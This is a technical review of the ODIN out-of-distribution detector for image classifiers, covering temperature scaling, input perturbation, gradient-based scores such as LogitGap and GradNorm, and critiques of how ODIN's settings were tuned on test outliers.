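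On CIFAR-10 networks without perturbation, detection improved as T rose, but the gains faded above about 100. The size of the logits explains why. With an average gap U1 of about 9, as in the ResNet-50, U2 is at least 81. The correction U2/(2T) is at least 0.4 at a temperature of 100, or roughly 5% of U1, and ten times smaller at 1,000. A network with logits ten times as large would need a temperature ten times as high to get equally close to the limit.

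### When a high temperature makes detection worse

A high temperature becomes harmful if the labels in the invented example are swapped. Suppose the familiar image has logits of 8, 4, 4 and 4 because its class is equally unlike all the others. The outlier, with logits of 10, 8, 0 and 0, might be a fox given to a network whose classes include dogs and cats. At a temperature of 1, the familiar image correctly scores higher, by 0.948 to 0.881. At 1,000, the fox scores higher because it is unlike most of the classes, which makes its average gap large. That average obscures the small difference between the fox's top two logits, which shows that the network barely separates the two classes the fox resembles.

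This could be one reason ODIN's best temperature was 1 when Liang and colleagues used 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers, since such objects can resemble several known classes. Tuning also gave a temperature of 1 for both kinds of noise when the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100. That result is harder to interpret because ε was tuned at the same time, and temperature affects the gradient that determines the perturbation.

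A competition entry, *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (2024), used a temperature of 1.1, which is also close to the ordinary value of 1. The best setting for one contest is weak evidence, but this is another case where the chosen temperature was far below 1,000.

### LogitGap

If a very high temperature only makes the softmax score rank images by U1, a detector could compute U1 directly. Liang, Hou and colleagues do this with a score they call LogitGap, which is exactly U1: the average of the K − 1 differences between the largest logit and each of the others. Computing it requires only one pass through the network, with no temperature or gradient.

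In practice they usually average over only the top-ranked classes, by default the top 20%. They leave out the lowest logits because these belong to classes unrelated to the image and look much the same for familiar images and outliers. Keeping all the classes gives U1, the high-temperature limit, and keeping only two gives the low-temperature limit, the difference between the top two logits. In a test on CLIP with 100 ImageNet classes, FPR95 was fairly stable when they kept between 20% and 50% of the classes, and worse near either limit, when they kept very few or nearly all of them.

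The paper also includes a theorem that compares the full LogitGap score with the softmax score. The theorem assumes that both detectors accept 95% of familiar images and that all logits lie between −1 and 1, as CLIP's raw similarity scores do. Under these assumptions, if T > 2(K − 1), the share of outliers that LogitGap accepts is no larger than the share softmax accepts at temperature T. The condition is T > 18 for ten classes and T > 1,998 for 1,000 classes.

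The proof doesn't establish that T > 2(K − 1) is enough. It requires T to be at least 2(K − 1) times a factor that depends on the softmax threshold and is always greater than 1. This factor also grows with T, and when the logits lie between −1 and 1, no temperature is high enough to meet the requirement.

A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Take three classes and a temperature of 5, which is above 2(K − 1) = 4. Suppose every familiar image has logits of 0.475, −0.475 and −0.475, and every outlier has logits of 1, 1 and −1. The average gap is 0.95 for the familiar images and 1 for the outliers, so LogitGap accepts every outlier. The softmax scores are 0.3768 for the familiar images and 0.3745 for the outliers, so softmax rejects every outlier.

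As the temperature rises, the softmax ranking matches U1 more and more closely, and in the limit neither method has an advantage. This conflicts with another claim by Liang, Hou and colleagues, that LogitGap's advantage grows with the temperature because softmax loses more information when it flattens the probabilities.

To illustrate the lost information, they give two sets of three logits that look quite different but both produce a softmax score of 0.70. LogitGap hardly separates them either, with average gaps of 1.540 and 1.543. Like the softmax score, LogitGap depends only on differences between logits, so it also ignores their overall level.

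The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, and the gains are modest but useful. With CLIP, ImageNet as the familiar data and three outlier collections, LogitGap lowered the average FPR95 to 75.2%, compared with 78.8% for the softmax score. With 100 ImageNet classes, it lowered the average from 49.9% to 44.2%.

Liang, Hou and colleagues also tried averaging a squared version of the differences. If they squared each difference separately, this score is U2 over the top-ranked classes, and it would increase with the unevenness that lowers the softmax score. The squared version improved the average FPR95 on ImageNet by less than one percentage point over the ordinary score.

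On the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, LogitGap did best, averaging 34.9% over six outlier collections, compared with 37.2% for the softmax baseline and 63.8% for ODIN. If that test used the default of 20%, LogitGap kept only two of the ten classes, and its score was the difference between the top two logits. That is at the opposite end of the range from ODIN's temperature of 1,000. ODIN's figure is not a direct test of U1 because it also includes the effect of perturbation. Still, familiar images had the larger average gap on this network, and that was not enough to make ODIN a good detector.

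### Ranking and calibration

Calibration uses the same formula for a different purpose. As Mattei and Loureiro describe, T is usually chosen to minimise the average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. At that temperature, the average loss on the examples equals the loss expected under the network's own probabilities. They show that there is a single best T as long as the network misclassifies at least one example and its logits are not all tied. If the network makes no mistakes, more confidence always lowers the loss, so the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero.

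This calculation uses no outliers and is meant to get the size of the probabilities right, but it can still reorder images as a side effect. In the invented example, the scores cross at a temperature of 1.87, which is low compared with the temperatures ODIN uses.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) reports a case where good calibration and good ranking of inputs conflict. An early-exit network has several classifiers at different depths and stops at the first one that is confident enough, which saves computation on easy images. The intermediate classifiers of such a network were calibrated on CIFAR-100, and their temperatures were then multiplied by 0.3 or 3. The lower temperature made the classifiers overconfident but gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated version. The paper's measure of how well each classifier ranked images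 for the stopping decision predicted performance better than calibration error did. The lower temperature also gave better ranking than the calibrated one, though this is not direct evidence about outliers because the task was to decide when to stop computing.

Temperature scaling is also a very restricted adjustment. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any method that multiplies the logits by a fixed matrix, adds a fixed vector, and never changes the predicted class gives the same probabilities as ordinary temperature scaling. A more flexible adjustment that keeps every prediction has to be nonlinear. One option is to let the temperature depend on the input, as Generalized ODIN later did within the classifier.

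## Why a small change to the input widens the gap

At a very high temperature, the softmax score already ranks images by U1, the average logit gap, so any further improvement has to come from changing the logits. ODIN changes them by slightly altering the input. This raises the scores of both familiar images and outliers, so it helps only if it raises those of familiar images more.

### The first-order effect

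Suppose an image has only two input values, and the gradient of its log score is 3 for the first and −2 for the second. ODIN raises the first value by ε and lowers the second by ε. The log score then rises by about 3ε + 2ε, or 5ε. With more input values, each adds ε times the absolute size of its gradient entry:

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it leaves out terms in ε² and higher powers.

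If a familiar image and an outlier start with the same score, the one with the larger gradient norm has the higher score after the step. ODIN therefore relies on familiar images having larger norms than outliers with similar scores. If the norms are the same, the step doesn't separate the two, and if the outliers have larger norms, it makes detection worse.

### How temperature changes the step

Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

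∇ₓ log S = (1/T) · Σ pᵢ (∇z_ŷ − ∇zᵢ)

Here ŷ is the predicted class, and each term is the gradient of one logit gap, weighted by the probability of the other class. The predicted class's own term is zero, so the remaining weights add up to 1 − S.

At a temperature of 1, the gradient therefore shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a score of 0.84 and a total weight of 0.16. If the largest logit were 10 instead of 4, the total weight would be about 0.0005.

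This shrinkage makes it misleading to compare gradient norms between groups of familiar and unfamiliar images. The model is usually more confident on familiar images, so their gradient norms can be smaller at T = 1 even if their logits respond more strongly to changes in the input. The shrinkage affects two images with the same score equally, since 1 − S is the same for both. It also doesn't reduce the size of ODIN's step, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

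Temperature also changes which gaps the step widens. Take the earlier example of a dog with logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for two other classes. At a temperature of 1, "cat" has more than 99.9% of the weight, so the step does little except widen the gap between "dog" and "cat". At 1,000, the three other classes have almost equal weights, and the gradient is approximately

∇ₓ log S ≈ (K − 1)/(KT) · ∇U1

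The step now raises the average gap, which is also what the score measures at this temperature. To first order, U1 rises by ε‖∇U1‖₁.

The effect can be large even though ε is tiny. Suppose a familiar image and an outlier both have U1 = 5, but the L1 norm of ∇U1 is 800 for the familiar image and 300 for the outlier. With ε = 0.0014, the familiar image gains 1.12 and the outlier 0.42:

| | U1 before | Norm of ∇U1 | U1 after | Score before, T = 1,000 | Score after, T = 1,000 |
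|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 5 | 800 | 6.12 | 0.10045 | 0.10055 |
| Outlier | 5 | 300 | 5.42 | 0.10045 | 0.10049 |

The scores assume ten classes. The step would also have put the familiar image ahead of an outlier with the same norm of 300 that started up to 0.7 higher.

A norm of 800 is not extreme for a CIFAR image, since it requires an average entry of only 0.26 across the 3,072 input values.

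### What the measurements found

An early version of the ODIN paper compares these norms for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues used the high-temperature approximation, so they were in effect measuring ‖∇U1‖₁. The norms tended to be smaller for the outlier datasets than for CIFAR-10, except for the cropped LSUN images.

That exception supports the explanation. Cropped LSUN was the only dataset whose outliers lacked the smaller gradients. When Liang and colleagues tuned ε for this network, it was also the only one for which the best value was zero, meaning that perturbing the input did not help.

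The exception does not hold for every network. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best ε for cropped LSUN was 0.0028 with the DenseNet and 0.0048 with the Wide ResNet. The size of the gradient therefore depends on both the images and what the network has learned.

Comparing whole groups doesn't show whether the norms also differ between images with the same score. The 2018 conference version of the paper checks this by grouping images by softmax score, at temperatures of 1 and 1,000. Familiar images tended to have larger norms than outliers with the same score. The first-order argument depends on this difference, but the evidence comes from one network and describes averages, so the norms of individual familiar images and outliers can still overlap.

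The near-failure on held-out CIFAR-100 classes, where the best ε was close to zero, is consistent with the same explanation, although the paper does not report gradient norms for that test.

### Why a large step fails

Increasing ε widens the gap only while the first-order formula remains accurate. Using the DenseNet with T = 1,000, Liang and colleagues got good results on cropped TinyImageNet with ε = 0.0012, but detection was worse with ε = 0.008. They attribute the decline to the higher-order terms of the expansion.

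In a ReLU network, higher-order effects on the logits appear when units switch on or off. Until then the logits are exactly linear in the input, but a switch changes the gradient abruptly. A large step can switch many units, so the gradient signs calculated at the start may no longer point towards a higher score. How much U1 rises then depends on parts of the network's response that the original gradient did not measure.

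Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) report in *Gradient Short-Circuit* that the directions that strengthen the predicted class stay fairly consistent around a familiar image but tend to conflict around an outlier. If so, a moderate step would achieve more of its predicted gain on familiar images, which could help ODIN beyond the difference in norms. Like that difference, this pattern is an observation about trained networks and not a consequence of the first-order formula.

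A large step can also change the predicted class, even though it is meant to strengthen that prediction. At a high temperature, the step raises the average gap, but one gap can shrink while the others grow. Suppose the gaps between the logit for "dog" and the logits for "cat" and two other classes change from 2, 10 and 10 to −0.5, 14 and 14. The average gap rises from 7.33 to 9.17, but "cat" now has the largest logit. ODIN uses the highest probability after the step as the score, so it would use the probability for "cat".

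ODIN's perturbation can give an outlier a high score for a class it doesn't resemble. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that a single gradient step could make a classifier confidently label noise as a frog or a truck. If ε were large enough, ODIN would turn outliers into adversarial examples.

The early ODIN paper includes a lemma showing that very small steps don't change the prediction. It assumes that every image has a top-two gap of at least some constant c, and that no logit changes at a rate above C with respect to any single input value. At a high enough temperature, the prediction stays the same if the step size ε is below c/(16dC), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR image with c = 1 and C = 0.5, the limit would be about 0.00004, far below the 0.0014 used in the experiments. The lemma covers the worst case, so larger steps can still leave the prediction unchanged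 for most images.

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, tuned ε for a DenseNet trained on skin lesions and got values of only 0 and 0.0002. They then deliberately chose ε = 0.2 and T = 2 because these settings reduced the softmax score's AUROC to 50%, the level of chance.

The large perturbation made outliers harder to detect from the network's output but easier to detect from its early layers. Kim and colleagues searched the network's internal activations for unusual patterns, using skin photographs taken under different conditions as outliers. The large perturbation raised the AUROC in the first convolutional layer from 41.6% to 85.4%. Combining all the layers they scanned gave 91.0%, compared with 74.5% for ODIN. ODIN's limit on ε therefore applies to detection from the softmax score, and a detector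 that uses other parts of the network may benefit from a very different perturbation.

### The units of ε

The effect of a given ε depends on the scale of the input. Most image pipelines standardise each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ for CIFAR-10 is typically about 0.25, so a pixel change of 0.0014 becomes a change of about 0.0056 in the standardised input. If a programmer instead adds 0.0014 directly to the standardised input, the pixel changes by only 0.00035.

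Some implementations divide the sign of the gradient by each channel's σ before multiplying by ε, so that a step in standardised units changes the pixel by exactly ε. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, from the outlier-detection library pytorch-ood, offers this division as an option but leaves it out by default. Its default ε is 0.05, about 36 times the original 0.0014. Even after allowing for a σ of 0.25, the pixel change is about nine times as large.

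With its default loss, this code also differs from ODIN in how it uses the temperature. It applies negative log-likelihood to the logits without first converting them to log probabilities. The loss is then −z_ŷ/T, so the step raises the predicted class's logit regardless of how the others change. Changing T has no effect on the result, because T doesn't affect the signs of this gradient and the code calculates the final score at a temperature of 1. A user can supply a different loss to get the original direction, but the final score will still use a temperature of 1.

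*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) is a more recent example of using the published value in a new setting. It applies ε = 0.0014 to standardised images, including ImageNet. Without a per-channel division, this changes the pixels less than in the original experiments. The paper reports a correlation for the ODIN score on ImageNet that holds at this ε but disappears when ε is about four times as large.

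Image size also affects the L1 norm of the gradient, which sums the absolute values of one entry per input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR image. The individual entries are often smaller because each pixel covers less of the picture, but the two effects need not cancel exactly.

Even with the same image size and units, the best ε depends on the network. For cropped TinyImageNet, Liang and colleagues chose 0.0005 for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.0028 for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100.

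### Gradients of the weights

Later researchers asked whether gradients could detect outliers without changing the input. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced the best-known method, GradNorm. Yixuan Li also co-wrote the ODIN paper.

GradNorm differentiates with respect to the network's weights instead of the image. The gradient measures how strongly the weights would have to change to make the output more uniform across the classes, and the score is its L1 norm. Huang and colleagues found larger norms for familiar images. GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% with ImageNet as the familiar data and four outlier collections, compared with 71.0% for the best of the other methods they tested.

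Huang and colleagues also tried using the predicted class as the target, which makes the loss −log S, the same quantity ODIN differentiates. This reversed the pattern, with familiar images having smaller gradient norms than outliers, and detection was much worse. They consider this unsurprising, because training reduces this loss on familiar data and so leaves small gradients.

That looks like evidence against ODIN's premise, but it is mostly an effect of confidence at T = 1. Let h be the list of features that the last layer receives. The L1 norm of the gradient of −log S with respect to the last layer's weights is

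(2/T) · (1 − S) · ‖h‖₁

At a temperature of 1, the factor 1 − S is close to zero for confident images, so the gradient norm is small. At a very high temperature, S is close to 1/K for every image, so the gradient norm depends almost entirely on the feature norm ‖h‖₁, which Huang and colleagues found tends to be larger for familiar images. The gradient norm can therefore be smaller for familiar images at a temperature of 1 and larger for them at a very high temperature.

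GradNorm's score is also proportional to the product of two terms: the feature norm and an output term, Σ|pᵢ − 1/K|, which measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. On ImageNet, the feature norm alone had an average FPR95 of 71.0% and the output term alone had 73.2%, so most of GradNorm's advantage came from combining them.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, took this as a reason to drop the gradient, since both parts are available after one forward pass. On six pairings of CIFAR-10, MNIST and house numbers, the output term alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. On ImageNet, multiplying the feature norm by an energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits) gave 87.9%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm.

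Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients help detect unfamiliar images because the network must learn new features to handle them. If that were right, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer, which only combines existing features. They designed a score that included a training example from each class, so that the network had to take those examples into account when fitting the new image. The last layer's gradients gave an AUROC of 92.5%, and those of the whole network only 78.7%.

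These results are strong evidence that GradNorm doesn't need gradients, but they don't show whether ODIN does. Igoe and colleagues suggest that any information earlier gradient methods use is easier to obtain in other ways, but their experiments cover only gradients with respect to weights. The gradient with respect to the image depends on how every feature responds to every pixel, and it does not reduce to a product of two numbers from the forward pass.

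### A step in the opposite direction

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge by reversing ODIN's step. It starts from the observation that a perturbation lowers confidence more for outliers than for familiar images. Its method, PRO, takes several small gradient steps that reduce the score and keeps the lowest score it finds.

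To first order, a step of size ε raises the log score by ε times the gradient norm, and the reverse step lowers it by the same amount. If familiar images have larger gradient norms than outliers at equal scores, ODIN's direction helps detection and the reverse direction hurts it. If outliers have the larger norms, the effects are reversed. The two directions therefore cannot both help for small steps on the same network, at the same temperature and with the same outliers.

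On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, adding PRO to the softmax baseline cut the average FPR95 over six outlier collections from 37.2% to 31.4%. FPR95 fell from 53.1% to 38.2% with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, but rose from 23.6% to 28.7% with MNIST digits. The better direction for the perturbation seems to depend on the outliers. The average AUROC barely changed, from 89.8% to 90.1%, so PRO helped mainly near the threshold.

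Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN fails on outliers that resemble familiar images because it makes the model falsely confident about them, while scores for familiar images are already too high to rise much. That limit applies at a temperature of 1, where a score near 1 has little room to rise. At ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000, every score is close to 1/K, and a familiar image's average gap, U1, can keep growing. Their explanation therefore needs evidence that U1 grows more for outliers than for familiar images, and the saturation of ordinary softmax scores doesn't show that.

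The conflict may arise partly because the two papers use different temperatures and outliers, and because PRO's repeated steps go beyond the first-order approximation. Chen and colleagues' plot of the changes in score also comes from an adversarially trained network, which has learned to keep its predictions stable when familiar images are perturbed.

Adversarial training should make ODIN worse, since it flattens the score around familiar images and removes the large gradients that ODIN relies on. ODIN's average AUROC was indeed lower on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (78.8%) than on the ordinary one (86.3%), even though the softmax baseline improved from 89.8% to 91.6%. The networks may differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that adversarial training caused the drop.

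*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies random changes to a network's features and reports that outliers tend to drift further. This method measures something different from ODIN, which explains the apparent contradiction between their results. It changes only the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data, so an outlier with a larger component there will drift further, whatever happens to its logit gaps when its pixels change.

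### An observation without a theory

The first-order formula explains how a difference in gradient norms becomes a difference in scores, but not why a trained network should have larger norms for familiar images.

The early ODIN paper includes a theorem that a suitable perturbation always improves detection. If the temperature is high enough, the theorem gives a range of useful values for ε, between one constant divided by d² and another divided by d. But it requires a very strong assumption about the second-largest logit. The average amount by which this logit exceeds those of the classes below the top one must be above some value λ₁ for every familiar image and below a smaller value λ₂ for every outlier. With ten classes, λ₁ and λ₂ must differ by more than 4.4.

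If that assumption were true, a threshold between λ₂ and λ₁ on this average would separate the two groups perfectly without any perturbation, and ODIN would be unnecessary. One unusual image in either group is enough to make the assumption false.

None of the later studies explains why familiar images can have larger input gradients than outliers. Chen and colleagues prove that low loss under adversarial training keeps the scores of perturbed familiar images above a certain level on average, but the proof does not cover outliers. Gu and colleagues describe a difference in the directions of gradients, and Igoe and colleagues rule out one explanation for gradients with respect to weights. The difference in the size of input gradients has been observed for some networks and outliers but fails to hold for others. The theory therefore cannot determine ε or guarantee that a positive value will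 help, so anyone using ODIN has to choose ε from data.

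## The objection that ODIN was tuned on test outliers

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and perturbation magnitude ε using images from the same outlier collections they tested on. Critics object that a detector in use has no such images, so ODIN may do worse in practice than in the published results.

### The tuning protocol

For each outlier collection, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images at random. They ran ODIN on these images with all 210 combinations of ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000) and 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images in the collection. They chose the settings separately for each network and collection.

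Liang and colleagues tuned and tested ODIN on separate outlier images, which guards against settings that happen to suit 1,000 particular images. That risk is small when there are only two settings to choose. They also tried tuning sets of 200 to 2,000 images and found that FPR95 levelled off above about 1,000. But keeping the images separate doesn't guard against settings that suit one kind of outlier, such as shrunken photographs of scenes, if the tuning and test images are all of that kind.

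A hospital that installs a classifier for chest X-rays can't know whether its first unfamiliar input will be an X-ray of a knee, an image from a faulty machine or a holiday photograph uploaded by mistake. It has plenty of familiar images, which are enough to set the threshold δ because δ only has to accept 95% of them. But FPR95 is the share of outliers that get accepted, so the hospital can't minimise it without some outliers. If it knew which outliers to expect and had 1,000 examples, it could train a second network to recognise them and might not need ODIN.

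The protocol also almost guaranteed that ODIN would match or beat the FPR95 of Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline on every pair of datasets, which makes that result less impressive. One of the 210 combinations, a temperature of 1 with ε = 0, is exactly the baseline. The chosen settings therefore can't have a higher FPR95 than the baseline on the tuning images, and they are unlikely to do much worse than it on other images from the same collection. The size of the reductions is better evidence for ODIN, though ODIN was tuned on 1,000 outliers and the baseline used none.

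### The chosen settings

The search selected these values of ε, as listed in the 2018 conference version. An early version of the paper gives somewhat different values for some pairs.

| Tuning outliers | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
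| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

The selected temperature was 1,000 in every case except the two kinds of noise with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, where it was 1. For networks trained on only 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, it was 1 for noise with all three network designs and for the 20 held-out classes.

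The best ε often depends more on the network than on the outliers. For every outlier collection, it was larger on both CIFAR-100 networks than on their CIFAR-10 counterparts. Cropped LSUN had the smallest ε on the CIFAR-10 networks and the largest on the CIFAR-100 networks, close to the top of the range.

The paper lists 21 values in steps of 0.0002, but two of the Wide ResNet values, 0.0005 and 0.0011, are not among them. The search for that network must have differed from the one the paper describes.

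### Tuning on one collection and testing on another

Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection and wrote that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". In the appendix, they support this by tuning ODIN on each of the seven collections in turn and testing the resulting settings on all seven. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six |
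|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The table here corrects two labelling errors in the original. The original labels two columns as cropped LSUN, but the second is evidently resized LSUN. It also seems to swap the two noise rows, because each has the baseline figure that the main results give for the other.

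Six of the seven tuning sets gave results identical to the last digit, almost certainly because they all produced the same detector. In the main experiments, the same six collections all led to T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. The identical results therefore show that different tuning outliers often lead to the same settings, but not that ODIN works equally well with different settings.

The seventh column is more informative. Tuning on cropped LSUN instead of another collection raises the FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%. Tuning on anything except cropped LSUN raises the FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%. The choice of tuning outliers therefore matters, but ODIN is still far better than the baseline on this network even with the worse choice.

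The seventh column probably also shows the effect of temperature alone, since tuning on cropped LSUN gave ε = 0 in the main experiments. If so, a temperature of 1,000 lowers the FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 40.7% to 14.9%, and perturbation lowers it further to 7.5%. Temperature accounts for most of the gain on every set of photographs, and perturbation makes detection worse on cropped LSUN. That would explain why the wrong tuning set did limited damage here, since all seven sets led to the same temperature and only ε changed. It would also be reasonable to set ε to zero instead of tuning it, as some later comparisons do.

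The Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 depends more on the tuning set. Its FPR95 on cropped LSUN is 35.0% with the baseline and 21.8% with ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN itself. When ODIN is tuned on one of the other collections, the FPR95 is between 28.1% and 31.3%. The worst choice is resized TinyImageNet, which loses nearly three quarters of the improvement over the baseline.

The experiment covers too narrow a range of cases to show that the choice of tuning set is "unimportant." Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and every tuning set was either noise or photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN or iSUN. The experiment leaves out the CIFAR-100 networks, one of which needed a temperature of 1 for noise and 1,000 for photographs. It also omits held-out classes, for which the best settings were close to the baseline. In their later revision, Liang and colleagues tuned ε on iSUN alone, and the DenseNet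 trained on CIFAR-100 then did clearly worse on resized TinyImageNet.

### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test that keeps the tuning outliers and the test outliers apart. They call it OD-test, and it uses three datasets at a time:

1. Train a classifier on the familiar dataset.
2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold to separate unused familiar images from a second dataset, the tuning outliers.
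3. Measure accuracy on further familiar images and on a third dataset, the test outliers.

They ran every method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets and averaged the results. The six familiar datasets ranged from MNIST digits, with 784 input values per image, to STL-10 photographs, with 27,648.

Shafaei and colleagues tested the softmax baseline, ODIN with its original range of settings, and OpenMax, an output layer that adds a probability for "unknown". Other methods measured how far an image was from the nearest training images, or how well a network could reconstruct it. They also tested two ways of averaging several predictions, and a model that estimates how probable each image is. Detectors that needed a classifier used one of two standard image networks, VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

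The clearest case of overfitting was an ordinary network trained to tell the familiar images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was only 68%, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the two-dataset test most overstated the performance of methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers.

ODIN has little of that freedom. It consistently beat the other methods on the larger images and was less sensitive than the softmax baseline to the choice of network. On small images, comparing an input with its nearest training images worked at least as well as the more complicated methods.

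But the methods ODIN outperformed were weak. On the larger images, the methods had average accuracies between about 60% and 78%, and Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of them was ready for use on such images. If a detector accepts 95% of familiar images, an accuracy of 78% means that it also accepts 39% of outliers, and an accuracy of 60% means that it accepts 75%. Both rates are far above the 4.3% reported in the ODIN abstract.

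The tuning outliers are only part of the reason for this gap. OD-test includes harder familiar datasets than CIFAR-10, and ODIN's accuracy depended on the number of classes. It was lower on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes. OD-test also uses the tuning outliers to set the threshold. If they are easy to detect, the threshold can be wrong for harder outliers, which lowers accuracy even if the detector ranks the images well. A real user could set the threshold from familiar images alone, so OD-test is stricter than it needs to be in this respect.

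### ODIN with mismatched outliers

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) ran a version of the same test in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, using AUROC to remove the threshold problem. They trained the DenseNet and the Wide ResNet from the ODIN experiments five times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. First they tuned ODIN on part of the collection they would test it on, as Liang and colleagues had done. Then they tuned it on each of the other collections and averaged the results.

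The table combines the results of the first test with the detailed results of the second, which are in the *Supplementary Material to “Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity”*. All figures are AUROCs in per cent. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Food-101 of photographs of dishes.

| Network and familiar data | Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN, same outliers | ODIN, other outliers |
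|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 92.7 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| | SVHN | 90.3 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| | Food-101 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 87.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| | SVHN | 77.4 | 91.6 | 80.2 |
| | Food-101 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 83.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 89.2 | 90.6 | 89.4 |
| | SVHN | 94.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| | Food-101 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 80.3 |
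| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 76.7 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| | SVHN | 79.8 | 93.5 | 83.1 |
| | Food-101 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 83.8 |

On resized TinyImageNet, ODIN loses only one or two points when the tuning outliers come from other collections, possibly because several of those collections, such as iSUN and resized LSUN, are similar to it. The loss is much larger on house numbers. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN improves on the baseline by 14 points when tuned on house numbers, but by less than 3 when tuned on other outliers. On Food-101, ODIN tuned on other outliers is worse than the baseline for all four networks.

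These are the bad cases, however. Mismatched ODIN has a higher AUROC than the baseline in 41 of the 49 pairings of a network with a test collection in the supplementary results, excluding versions of the cropped images with a border. Some of the gains are large, such as the rise from 81.6% to 96.1% on MNIST digits with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The averages also include tuning sets that few people would choose for a classifier of photographs, such as handwritten digits and random noise, so someone who tuned on a sensible set of photographs might do better than the last column suggests.

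A user might also be unlucky with their tuning set, because the results vary a lot. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, mismatched ODIN has an average AUROC of 61.6% on Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 31.8 points. Differences between the five trained networks explain part of this spread, but the baseline's standard deviation is only 13.5 points, so some tuning sets must give very good settings for detecting noise and others very bad ones. A user with no noise images couldn't tell which kind they had.

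Even with perfectly matched tuning outliers, two results are slightly worse than the baseline, both for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues chose settings to minimise FPR95, and settings that improve FPR95 can still worsen the AUROC.

### The border on the cropped images

Techapanurak and colleagues also found that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN test images that Liang and colleagues released for ODIN have a black border two pixels wide. The border covers 23% of a 32 by 32 image, or 240 of its 1,024 pixels. Ordinary CIFAR images don't have this border, so it could make the crops easier to detect regardless of what they show.

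With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and matched tuning, removing the border from the cropped images lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.5% to 88.5% on TinyImageNet and from 94.7% to 87.9% on LSUN. Without the border, the crops were about as hard to detect as the resized images, on which ODIN got 88.1% for TinyImageNet and 90.4% for LSUN.

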